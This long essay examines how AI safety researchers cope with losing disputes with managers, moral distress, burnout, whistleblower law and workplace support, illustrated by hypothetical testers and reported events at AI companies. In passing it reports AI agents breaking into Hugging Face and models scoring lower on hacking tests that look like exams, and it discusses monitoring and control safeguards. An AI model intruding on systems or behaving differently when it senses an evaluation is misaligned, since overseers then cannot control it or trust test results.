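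Whatever Leila decides, she now needs either a new reason to trust the company or a lower level of trust in it. Before she writes either down, she should read the new policy's appendix on commitments related to competitors. She should also copy the exact words she is relying on and note the version number, because Anthropic had released three newer versions after 3.0 by 26 May.

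## Disagreeing inside the organisation over a long time

Leila decides to stay at Anthropic and to trust it less. That deals with the old pledge, but she will still be there when managers next do something she objects to. Ruth has already been through this six times. Before the first disputed launch, she spent a weekend preparing her request for more testing time. Her managers thanked her, asked good questions and kept the launch date. She assumed her evidence had been too thin and prepared the second request more thoroughly, but they again thanked her and kept the date. By the fourth, she was writing the request in twenty minutes. After the sixth, she has to choose between giving up and going to somebody else.

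### Leaders who agree

Daniel Kokotajlo had a similar experience at OpenAI. He told The New York Times in 2024 that he had urged Sam Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", meaning to spend more on guarding against AI's risks and less on improving the models. By his account, Altman said he agreed, but little changed.

An employee who hears "no" can look for a better argument or a more senior listener. If she hears "yes", she has to wait, and it may take her half a year to find out that nobody is doing anything. She may also feel foolish complaining about someone who says he is on her side.

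A leader's agreement can be sincere. Altman told staff in September 2026 that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, but The Straits Times reports that companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause. A leader in that position may mean "I would do this if the others did". It helps if the researcher asks him what would have to happen first and who is working on it. If he has no answer, she shouldn't count his agreement as a decision.

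Altman has also been much blunter. When staff raised concerns about OpenAI's new contracts with the Pentagon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, which relays a New Yorker profile, he replied that they might approve of a strike on Iran and disapprove of an invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." There is a respectable case for leaving decisions about the use of force to elected governments. But whether OpenAI should sell to the armed forces at all is the company's own decision, and his reply didn't address it.

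Sometimes managers reject an objection because of the schedule, and later events make the objectors look right. In October 2026, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about two OpenAI employees who had warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives had answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. This exchange took place months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The Democrats relied on a New York Times report for this account. OpenAI has since said that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it ran them on a replay of the incident. The replay was an easy test because the engineers knew what had happened, but the result suggests the two employees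 were asking for something useful.

In a statement reprinted by Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders say that staff debate safety every day, often in a "spirited and highly critical" way, and that the company encourages this. Kokotajlo's account is compatible with theirs, since a company can debate safety every day and rarely change a decision as a result. OpenAI could show whether these debates affect its decisions by telling staff how many launches it delayed in the past year after someone objected.

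Six refusals are good evidence that a seventh request will fail. Suppose Ruth at first thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her managers are persuadable, and that persuadable managers grant one such request in three while others grant none. Her first request then has a 17 per cent chance of success. After six refusals, the chance that her managers are persuadable has fallen to 8 per cent, and a seventh request has a less than 3 per cent chance of success. An email may still be worth sending at those odds if the model is dangerous enough. But Ruth can infer little from her managers' refusals about how the board would respond, because the board has never heard her argument.

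### Fear and futility

Many employees never object at all. In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, many of them in professional jobs such as consulting and finance. Thirty-four remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. People could give several reasons. Twelve of the 40 said they feared being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, 11 worried about damaging a relationship, ten thought speaking up would make no difference, and nine feared punishment. The sample is far too small to show how common each reason is in general, but most of what these people feared was social and much less serious than losing their jobs.

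The belief that speaking up is futile may matter more than those interviews suggest. James Detert, Ethan Burris and David Harrison reported in 2010 that more than a quarter of respondents to an American survey had kept quiet about routine problems to avoid wasting their time, not because they feared the consequences.

Researchers may stop raising objections because they are afraid or because they expect to be ignored, and an employer who confuses the two will choose the wrong remedy. An anonymous hotline may help someone who is afraid, but someone who has watched managers ignore six good objections will expect them to ignore a seventh made through the hotline. A researcher can find out which reason is stopping her by imagining that she could object in perfect secrecy. If she still wouldn't bother, fear isn't her main reason.

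By October 2026, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Three weeks before the firings, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy to be allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Afterwards, Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni found it "hard to not become cynical", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Wang also worried that employees would be too afraid to be honest with auditors, which would weaken the outside checks the company was setting up.

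Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues said they were afraid to raise safety concerns. Frightened or angry colleagues are probably the most likely to call him, so his account doesn't show how widespread the fear was. OpenAI says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns, but a denial won't do much to reassure staff who can't see the evidence. An outside reviewer whom both sides accepted could read the file and publish one sentence on whether dissent had played any part.

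In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies, and not for her objections. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that almost nobody can prove that such a firing was retaliation. Outsiders can't rule out the company's explanation either. So staff have to guess why she was fired, and cautious people will assume that objecting could get them fired too.

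### What each defeat leaves behind

In 2009, Elizabeth Epstein and Ann Hamric proposed that moral distress builds up in nurses and doctors who go through it repeatedly. The distress rises during an episode and falls afterwards, but not all the way, and they called what remains "moral residue". The next episode starts from this higher level and reaches a higher peak, a pattern they called a crescendo.

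Suppose each lost argument adds five points to Ruth's distress, and four of them fade after the launch. The first argument takes her to 5. By the start of the sixth, the points left over from the earlier arguments add up to 5, so she reaches 10 even though the dispute is no worse than the first. Her managers, who see her close to tears over two days of testing, may decide that she has become difficult.

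Epstein and Hamric expected people whose moral distress builds up over time to become numb to the moral side of their work, object more and more forcefully, or burn out. They drew the rising curve of distress as an illustration, without measuring anyone's distress. Some later evidence fits the curve. Peter Dodek and colleagues surveyed staff in 13 Canadian intensive care units and reported in 2016 that moral distress rose with years of experience among nurses, though not in the other professions. But they surveyed each person only once, and the most distressed nurses may already have left, which would hide part of any increase. People also get used to things, which would work against a build-up of distress. Finding out which effect is stronger would require following the same people for years, and no one appears to have done this with AI researchers.

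If Ruth suspects that she is reacting to more than the present dispute, she can ask herself whether she would be this upset if it were the first. If she wouldn't, she should ask for a meeting about all six launches. A disagreement over two days of testing is minor on its own, but her managers should explain why they have refused six requests in a row.

### Tempered radicals

Some people keep objecting for decades without leaving or giving in. In 1995, Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully called them "tempered radicals", meaning people committed to both their organisation and a cause at odds with its culture. Their examples included feminists in business schools. "Tempered" can mean moderated, and it also describes steel toughened by repeated heating and cooling.

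Meyerson and Scully recommended small wins, which are limited changes that a person can bring about without much authority. Ruth's report template still has no space for doubts. Getting one added might take her a month and wouldn't delay any launch, but the next evaluator's doubts would then reach the report's readers. She would also learn who is willing to help her, which would be useful in a bigger dispute later.

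This way of working causes its own strain. Critics outside the company may think Ruth has sold out, while some colleagues doubt her loyalty. Both groups may call her a hypocrite, and she may partly agree. Meyerson and Scully also warned that a tempered radical may put off her real objection until she has more influence, and by then may have spent so long fitting in that she no longer wants to raise it.

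Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argued in a 2025 essay called *Ten people on the inside* that about ten employees who worry about losing control of AI models could do a good deal of good even at a company that is racing ahead and doesn't much care about that risk. They couldn't stop a launch, but they could probably get some computing power and permission for safeguards that need few resources and don't make the models less useful, such as having one model check what another is doing. They could also gather evidence of danger for people who have more power.

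OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack supports his point that better monitoring inside a company can matter. The argument is weaker if the dangerous problems turn out to be expensive to fix, because the ten could then only make the company look more careful than it is. They also need their colleagues' goodwill, so they have to let many things pass, and each time it will seem sensible to save their objections for something worse. Anyone who stays because of this argument should be able to name the safeguard she expects to get adopted this year. If she can't, or if she named the same one last year, she may be achieving little, however comforting she finds the argument.

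### From a quiet word to a regulator

There are several ways to object, and Ruth has used only the cheapest.

| Step | What it costs | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Private word with whoever can decide | Some goodwill | He agrees, and a month later nothing has happened |
| Written objection that asks for a decision by a date | A day's work, and a manager who may feel cornered | The date passes, or the reply praises the memo and decides nothing |
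| Formal channel, such as a safety committee or hotline | Her manager may find out, even if she is anonymous | Nobody reports progress, or the case closes without a reason |
| Collective action | Weeks of organising, and resentment from some colleagues | Managers thank everyone and do none of what they asked |
| Regulator | A lawyer's fees, months of worry, perhaps her future at the company | No reply, or an office with nobody who can judge the finding |

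It usually makes sense to take these steps in order, because each is harder to undo than the last. But if a researcher thinks people could die because of a launch four days away, she shouldn't spend three of those days waiting for a manager to answer an email.

A written objection should fit on a page. Ruth's could read: "The model scores much lower on hacking tests that look like exams, so our results may understate the risk. I ask for six more weeks. Please decide by Thursday, before the launch review, and if the answer is no, please write down why." Because the memo asks for a specific decision by a specific date, she will know by Friday whether she has failed, instead of slowly working it out over the winter. Managers often prefer to talk, partly because a memo can later turn up in court or in a newspaper, but the same risk tends to get a memo more attention. She should write it on the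 company's systems and keep it there.

Korbak partly won his dispute inside OpenAI over METR's access. He argued that the evaluator wouldn't get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack, while the head of safety research wanted to protect the company's intellectual property. OpenAI then allowed a limited inquiry, and METR's report alarmed the whole industry, so the partial win was worth having. An objector who counts only complete victories may wrongly conclude that nothing she does has any effect.

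OpenAI's formal safety bodies include the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed all three in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they wrote after OpenAI dismissed them. They wrote that Balesni had kept his managers informed while he took his proposal on readable reasoning as far as the board, and that he had understood that senior people supported it. OpenAI disputes the researchers' account of their conduct, but an employee deciding whether to go over her manager's head will surely think about Balesni's dismissal.

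The closest thing to a survey of whether insiders trust such channels is the AI Whistleblower Initiative's research mentioned earlier, which found that most people inside frontier companies didn't know whether their employer had a whistleblowing policy. That measures awareness more than trust, though people can hardly rely on a channel they have never heard of. A company shouldn't be reassured by a low number of reports. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied about two million internal reports at American companies and found in 2020 that companies with more reports tended to have fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements later. The most likely reason is that staff report more where they expect managers to act, so problems come out before they reach a court.

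### Signing together

A letter with many names protects its signatories, but only if enough people sign. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that whether enough people join in can depend on one person. In a team of ten testers, one might be willing to sign a letter alone, another once it has one name, another once it has two, and so on up to a tester who needs nine. All ten sign. But if the tester who needed one name reads about the firings at OpenAI and decides she needs two, only the first tester signs, even though nine of the ten feel exactly as they did before. A manager who sees that letter will think only one person on the team is unhappy.

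Organisers of a petition can collect names privately and publish them only if, say, 50 people sign. Someone has to hold the list, and should not keep it on a company laptop.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the best-known early letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, to allow open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous hotline. At least this kind of dissent had clearly become safer two years later, when more than 1,300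 people signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, 394 of them from OpenAI by the fired researchers' count.

Google's staff have seen collective action both succeed and fail. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. In 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a contract with Israel. In 2025 it dropped the promise about weapons, so that part of the Maven protest's success was temporary. When staff protested again in April 2026, over a deal that let the Pentagon use Google's models for classified work, the company kept the deal. By then OpenAI was also working for the Pentagon, so a refusal might have passed the work to a rival, which had been less of a worry in 2018.

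Staff elsewhere have had more success. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that researchers had criticised, and that employees say they helped move the company towards supporting regulation. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. They have this influence because the companies would struggle to replace their best scientists. OpenAI told Curi that it welcomes internal debate but bases its policy on what it sees in its own technology. Public hostility to AI was also growing, so executives may have acted for that reason and let the researchers take the credit.

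After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. She encouraged people who were staying to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". One of the group's aims is to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". This aim is narrower than asking for a slower industry, and easier to check because a company's commitments are in writing. But the company can rewrite them, as Leila found, so the group also needs a plan for that.

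### When the chief executive signs too

According to Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*, Dario Amodei and the OpenAI co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba signed "Pacing the Frontier". This is partly a success for the people who had been worrying in private, because an Anthropic employee is unlikely to get into trouble for signing what her chief executive signed.

But the letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. It doesn't ask Anthropic or OpenAI to act alone, so an executive can sign it in good faith and keep next month's launch date. If Ruth then asks for six more weeks, he can tell her that he agrees with her about the pace and has said so publicly, but that governments have to act first. She again has a leader who listens and agrees but doesn't delay the launch. Signing the letter also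 no longer shows that someone disputes the company's course, because people who set that course have signed it too.

The endorsement may still be sincere. Amodei may want a rule that binds everyone and think that slowing down alone would be useless. He has also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators in, whatever other companies do. But it matters to a dissenter whether her employer can grant a request alone or needs others to act. Once leaders have endorsed a broad letter, the next one should probably ask for something they can grant on their own, such as a minimum test period before each launch.

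In their letter, the fired OpenAI researchers asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, avoid making its models harder to monitor, and write clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety groups. Engadget reports that, according to Wang, OpenAI's leaders claimed to "strongly agree" with the letter. The company announced the first assessors the following month, though it says it was already finalising the contracts. Its research leaders agreed that preserving monitoring "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", but gave no date for making one. It is odd for a company to endorse so much of a letter from people it has just fired. The firings may really have been about something else, or the company may object less to an opinion than to how people act on it.

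### What the law protects

Ordinary American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct. The signatories of the 2024 letter pointed out that many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It bars frontier companies from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. The employee needs reasonable cause for her belief but doesn't have to be right. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If Ruth uses the channel and hears nothing for six weeks, she can point to a missed update.

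SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. Ruth almost certainly qualifies, while a capabilities researcher like Coxon probably wouldn't. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. For cyberattacks, the definition covers models that act without meaningful human oversight. An attack on hospitals in which a criminal group directs the model might therefore fall outside it, even though this is what Ruth feared. She might have a better case if the company had published a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or hadn't followed its own published safety framework, because the law covers those too.

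SB 53 protects an employee's reports to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, and to people inside the company who have authority over her or the power to investigate. It doesn't protect messages to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. If the company fires her after a protected report, she must show that the report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, to a high standard, that it would have fired her anyway. This partly solves the problem of proof that Sayidali and colleagues describe, but only for the employees and reports that the law covers.

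British law is broader in that it also protects workers who reasonably believe that they are disclosing, in the public interest, a danger to somebody's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. It has done so since 1998, and employers can't use contracts to forbid protected disclosures. This should interest Google DeepMind's staff in London, although the conditions are much stricter for anyone who goes to the press.

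The United States has no comparable federal law for AI workers. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role, and would protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a shortcut that any senator can block, but the bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The House Democrats who wrote to Altman asked him to promise in the meantime that OpenAI wouldn't fire people who share safety information.

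Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could change the state laws. Introduced in July 2026, it would require companies that train frontier models to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept independent reviews. The office of one of its sponsors said it would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. An employee who relies on SB 53 would need to check whether the Act's final text kept that law's protections for staff.

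Bills that haven't passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, but what they will do about AI policy is still unclear, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Grassley will lose his chair, but his bill may well return because it has supporters in both parties. An employee thinking of reporting something this winter still has to go by current law.

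## Support from colleagues, clinicians and employers

Ruth has too much work, has lost six arguments and, since the attack on the hospitals, has regretted signing a summary. She may need a different kind of help for each problem. A lawyer can tell her which reports the law protects, but that won't relieve her tiredness.

### Rest and workload

When Hieu Pham left OpenAI, he wrote about his declining mental health and blamed "intensive work". According to Hindustan Times' *‘I am burnt out’*, he was proud of what he had helped to build at OpenAI and xAI, and planned to take a break and look for a cure. If overwork was the only cause, he needed a lighter workload far more than a say in launch decisions.

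Much of the research on remedies for burnout concerns doctors. In 2017 Maria Panagioti and colleagues combined 19 controlled studies covering about 1,550 doctors. Programmes that changed the organisation, for example by rearranging shifts or cutting workloads, lowered burnout by 0.45 standard deviations, while programmes that taught doctors to cope better lowered it by 0.18. The average doctor was less burned out than about 67 per cent of the comparison group after an organisational change, and about 57 per cent after a coping course. Different studies tested the two approaches on different doctors, so other causes may explain part of the gap.

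Outside medicine, Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues reported in 2025 on 2,896 employees at 141 organisations that tried a four-day week for six months without cutting pay. Burnout fell more than at 12 companies that kept their usual hours. But the 141 organisations had volunteered and had spent weeks beforehand dropping pointless meetings, so they were probably better run than most.

Shorter hours may not help much when the deadline is the problem. If a researcher moves to a four-day week but still has three weeks to test a model, she has 12 working days instead of 15. She might sleep better but feel more ashamed of her report because she tested less.

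Holidays also help, but it is unclear for how long. A 2009 analysis of seven studies by Jessica de Bloom and colleagues found that most of the benefit disappeared within a month of returning to work, while a larger analysis in 2025 found that it lasted longer. WIRED reported in June 2025 that OpenAI was largely closing for a week so that staff, many of whom had been working more than 80 hours a week, could recover. The break did not change the jobs they returned to.

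### Courses and apps

Employers often prefer to offer support that employees can use on their own. *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (Fleming, 2024) used a survey of 46,336 British workers at 233 organisations to compare those who had taken part in resilience training, mindfulness, wellbeing apps and similar programmes with those who hadn't. The participants appeared no better off on several measures of wellbeing.

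The survey questioned people at a single point in time, so its results depend heavily on who had signed up for the programmes. If unhappy people are more likely to take a mindfulness class, the class could help them a lot but only bring them level with colleagues who never needed it. Fleming (2023) tried to allow for this in *Estimating effects of individual-level workplace mental wellbeing interventions*, an earlier analysis of 27,919 workers at 143 organisations. He matched participants with similar colleagues at the same organisation, and looked separately at people who had recently felt unwell from stress at work. He still found no clear benefit from most programmes.

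In the published study, some programmes were associated with slightly worse wellbeing, which Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre thinks reflects who took part. Volunteering was the exception in the working paper, with a small positive effect, but this may be overstated because cheerful people may be more likely to volunteer.

In the same working paper, people with some discretion over their tasks scored about a standard deviation higher on wellbeing, and those who faced unrealistic time pressure or bullying scored much lower. These are also correlations, and unhappy people may be more likely to see a deadline as unrealistic. Still, the findings point to working conditions that a meditation app can't change.

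Randomised trials avoid the bias that arises when people choose whether to sign up for a programme. In one such trial, 358 British military recruits received a resilience programme designed for the Royal Air Force and 349 received standard training, according to Medical Xpress (2018). The researchers surveyed the recruits when they arrived, nine weeks later and after three months, and found no difference between the groups, HR Dive reports. Standard military training may already teach people to cope with pressure, which would hide some of the programme's benefit. Even so, a company that wants to help its testers has little reason to start with a resilience course.

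### Power to act

Moral distress should ease when people get the power to act, but hospitals have rarely tested this. In *Interventions to Address Moral Distress in Nurses and Other Healthcare Professionals*, Lang-Illievich, Danninger and colleagues (2026) searched for every published study of an attempt to reduce moral distress among health workers and found 32. Thirteen tested courses, and nine tested some form of ethics discussion or consultation. Only one dealt mainly with the source of the distress, through a policy that let nurses call in palliative care specialists on their own authority. The equivalent for Ruth would be a rule letting any evaluator extend a test by a week without asking a manager.

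Of the 21 studies that showed whether moral distress had changed, eight reported a clear reduction, four a mixed result, eight no change and one an increase.

| Design | Studies | Clear reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 4 | 2 |
| Comparison group, not random | 5 | 1 |
| No comparison group | 12 | 5 |

The last row is the least reliable, because people tend to accept help when they feel worst. In the earlier example, four of the five points that a lost argument adds to Ruth's distress fade after the launch. If she attends a workshop when her distress peaks and fills in a questionnaire a month later, her score will drop by four points even if the workshop had no effect.

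All eight reductions came from courses, ethics consultation or a mindfulness programme, so the policy on palliative care doesn't seem to be among them. The remedy that best fits the definition of moral distress is therefore almost untested. Lang-Illievich and colleagues add that their review would have missed a hospital that hired more nurses, unless someone had presented the hiring as a remedy for moral distress. Failed reforms are also less likely to be published.

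There is even less evidence from psychiatric wards. In *Moral distress among acute mental health nurses*, Lamoureux, Mitchell and Forster (2024) set out to assess how well the remedies worked, but the ten studies they found measured or explored the nurses' distress without testing a way to reduce it.

### An hour a month with colleagues

Schwartz Rounds are monthly meetings, usually over a free lunch, where hospital staff talk about the emotional side of their work. A few people describe a case or experience that affected them. A senior clinician and a trained facilitator then lead a discussion with the audience, who may number a hundred and don't have to speak. Participants talk about what the work was like for them and deliberately avoid solving problems or making plans.

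Dawson, McCarthy and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a group intervention to reduce the psychological distress*, followed staff at ten British healthcare organisations for eight months. Among 51 people who attended at least half of the group sessions, called Rounds, the share distressed enough to benefit from professional help fell from 25 to 12 per cent (from about 13 people to 6). Among 233 people who never attended, it fell from 37 to 34 per cent. Rounds had no measurable effect on engagement with work, compassion or self-reflection.

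After adjusting for job, seniority, earlier distress and other differences, the researchers estimated that the odds of distress were about 80 per cent lower for attenders than for non-attenders (an odds ratio of 0.197), although their discussion section gives the reduction as 19.7 per cent. The margin of error is wide, running from an 18 per cent reduction to a 95 per cent reduction.

The difference could also come from who chose to attend. The regulars were less distressed and more engaged with their work from the start. A more awkward problem is that the researchers could only identify regulars after eight months. A nurse who came once and then became too busy or too miserable to return counted as neither a regular nor a non-attender, so she dropped out of the comparison. This alone would make the regulars look healthier at the end. The researchers decided against random assignment because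 Rounds are voluntary and they thought it wrong to withhold something they expected to help.

Rounds would suit an AI company in one respect, because Ruth could describe how it feels to sign a report she doubts without revealing what is in it. In a small team, her colleagues would probably guess which report she meant, so a company would do better to mix people from many teams. Rounds also avoid planning by design, so a company would still need a different kind of meeting to address six lost arguments about launch dates.

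### Therapy for moral injury

After the hospital attack, Ruth may need a clinician. Williamson, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Moral injury prevention and intervention*, reviewed the therapies for moral injury and concluded that none is yet clearly the best. Most of the trials treated soldiers or veterans, many of whom had post-traumatic stress disorder.

| Therapy | People treated | Sessions | Result |
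|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Disclosure | 62 marines and sailors | 8 | PTSD symptoms fell about as much as with an established PTSD therapy |
| Trauma-Informed Guilt Reduction | 74 veterans | 6–7 | PTSD, depression and shame fell, but quality of life didn't change |
| Impact of Killing | 17 veterans | 6–8 | PTSD and distress fell, but return to community life was no better than in the comparison group |
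| Restore and Rebuild | 20 British veterans | 20, online | PTSD, depression, alcohol misuse and distress from moral injury fell |

The first three trials assigned people at random to the therapy or to something else. The last was a pilot study without a comparison group, so some of its patients might have improved without the therapy. Several of the people who wrote the review also developed the therapy.

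According to *The role of measurement in moral injury care*, clinicians tested the first three therapies before anyone had a scale for the symptoms of moral injury. They mostly selected patients for PTSD symptoms instead, which tend to involve fear. Someone like Ruth, who feels a lot of shame but isn't especially afraid, might not have got into these trials.

Many PTSD treatments help patients correct mistaken beliefs, such as an accident victim's belief that she caused the crash. Ruth is partly right to blame herself, because she did sign. Williamson and colleagues warn that therapy designed to correct mistaken beliefs may not suit people who have good reason to blame themselves. In newer therapies, therapists try to help the patient examine what was within her power at the time, judge herself less harshly, and act on her values again. Some also include making amends. Ruth might work out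 that she was one of several people who could have delayed the launch, accept her share of the blame, and spend a month helping other evaluators look for the exam effect.

Therapy for moral injury should ideally take place after the patient is no longer exposed to its cause. This is difficult for a researcher whose injury comes from summaries she has to sign every few weeks. Her employer could take her off that duty while she is in treatment, without moving her to another job or telling her team why.

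A company should be careful about calling everyone to a general debriefing after an incident. A review that Williamson and colleagues discuss linked such sessions to worse outcomes. Staff found support more acceptable when it was offered in groups led by someone they thought credible who knew the demands of their work.

### Where safety staff can turn, and what they can say there

Anthropic and OpenAI have both listed mental health support among the benefits in their job advertisements. Employer-paid counselling often covers only a few sessions. The provider normally tells the employer how many people used the service, but not who they were. When the employer orders an assessment, for instance to decide whether someone is fit to work, it receives the result, so a researcher should know before an appointment which of the two it is.

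Ruth may prefer to pay for a therapist herself. The therapists Luisa Rodriguez talked to, who mostly treat people working on existential risks, would understand her quickly. A therapist new to the field may need several sessions to learn what an evaluation is, and may mistake a considered estimate of danger for a symptom. But the AI safety community is small, so a specialist may also treat Ruth's manager or former flatmate. He may also believe that her work is too important to give up. Ruth can ask at the start how he handles such overlaps and whether he has ever helped a client decide to leave a job.

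A therapist's duty of confidentiality doesn't release Ruth from her own. American trade secret law protects someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official in order to report a suspected violation of the law, but it doesn't protect someone who reveals one to a therapist. Usually she doesn't need to reveal the secret to get help. A therapist can do a good deal for her if she says only, "I signed something I had doubts about, and people were hurt." But he can't judge from that how serious the doubts were or how much anyone could have foreseen, so he should be slow to tell her that it wasn't her fault.

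Courts in the United States generally can't force a therapist to disclose what a patient has said. But if Ruth later sues her employer for emotional distress, its lawyers may be able to get her therapist's notes. Anyone considering both therapy and a lawsuit should raise this with their own lawyer early on.

Colleagues already support one another in the encrypted chats and private dinners described earlier. Rethink Wellbeing, a charity that grew out of the effective altruism movement, has also run small online groups in which people practise techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy with a trained peer. Members can compare sleep, guilt and bad managers, but they can't discuss the model they work on with someone from another company. They can discuss it with a colleague on the same project, who may be the only person who really understands, but she may also sit on Ruth's next promotion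 panel. OpenAI fired three researchers in a dispute that involved Signal messages, so a careful group would agree in advance what to keep out of the chat and have the hardest conversations in person.

People who wonder whether their worry is reasonable can get independent advice from Third Opinion, a service run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative. It lets insiders ask outside experts questions anonymously, without sharing confidential material. Ruth could ask whether models often score worse on tests that look like exams, and what evaluators usually do about it. A question closer to her own case would get a more useful answer, but would also make it easier for her employer to work out who asked. The Signals Network, a charity for whistleblowers, helps some of them find psychological and legal support, but most people who need a therapist have no wrongdoing to report.

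### What an employer can change

A company could start by giving written reasons when it rejects an objection. Whoever rejects Ruth's request would say in a paragraph whether they doubt her evidence, think the risk is small, or think six more weeks wouldn't reduce it. She could then look for better evidence, suggest another safeguard or find out that she was wrong.

Some evidence from factories suggests that explanations matter. In 1990 Jerald Greenberg reported on two plants where a company had cut pay by 15 per cent for ten weeks. At one, the company's president spent about an hour and a half explaining the reasons, apologising and answering questions. At the other, staff got a brief announcement. Theft rose at both, but much less where staff had heard the full explanation, and fewer of them quit. With so few plants, some other difference between them may explain the results.

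A right to decline a project would help people like the Google DeepMind staff who objected to military work. Microsoft offered something close to this in 2018, when its president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company would support employees who wanted to move to other work because of its military contracts. But if the people who most dislike a contract leave the team, those who remain are less likely to notice its problems. A company could reduce this loss by letting people who decline a project keep reading and commenting on its safety reports. It would also have to check a year later that it hadn't denied them a promotion for refusing.

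An ombudsman listens in confidence, explains the options and can carry a concern to managers without naming anyone. Unlike the formal channels described in the previous section, he doesn't investigate complaints or rule on them. Ruth could ask him whether other teams had lost the same argument. His independence depends on who can dismiss him, so he should report to the board and serve a fixed term. Even then, a lawsuit could force the disclosure of what he hears, because in 1997 an American appeals court refused to recognise a legal privilege for conversations with a company's ombudsman.

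A company could protect a fortnight after each launch for testers to finish the experiments they had to abandon. It could reduce secrecy by keeping a list of outside researchers and the topics that staff may discuss with them. It could also give staff earlier access to equity by letting shares vest every month from the start and allowing former employees to sell on the same terms as current ones. The equity changes would support staff partly by making it easier for them to leave.

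Of these measures, cutting workloads has the best evidence behind it, though that evidence comes from hospitals and companies that volunteered. There is a little evidence for giving explanations. The case for the right to decline, the ombudsman, protected time, less secrecy and earlier equity rests more on reasoning about what causes the strain than on trials. Some of these are cheap enough to try anyway. But Williamson and colleagues warn that staff may feel betrayed again if an organisation claims to have learned from an event and then doesn't carry out the recommendations. A company should probably promise two changes and make them rather than announce all seven and fail to carry them out.

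### Does support keep people quiet?

Critics of workplace wellbeing programmes think the programmes treat the employee for a fault in the organisation. Fleming quotes Britain's Trades Union Congress, which complained that they go about "changing the worker, and not the workplace". He also cites the sociologist David Frayne, who argues that such programmes teach people to blame themselves by placing the problem inside the individual. Other critics think a programme gives employers an excuse, because they can point to it whether or not it works.

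At an AI company, support could do harm even if it worked well. Suppose Ruth finds an excellent therapist, sleeps properly again and stops minding three-week test windows. Her employer keeps a calm, experienced tester whose name reassures customers, and the next model gets no more testing than the last. She might have been better off leaving in the autumn, when she still minded. Greenberg's factory illustrates the same danger, where the staff who heard the full explanation stole less and stayed longer, though their pay was just as low.

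Williamson and colleagues describe moral distress as a natural response that can prompt people to do the right thing, such as standing up for a mistreated patient. A treatment that removed Ruth's distress but left her powerless might therefore take away her reason to object.

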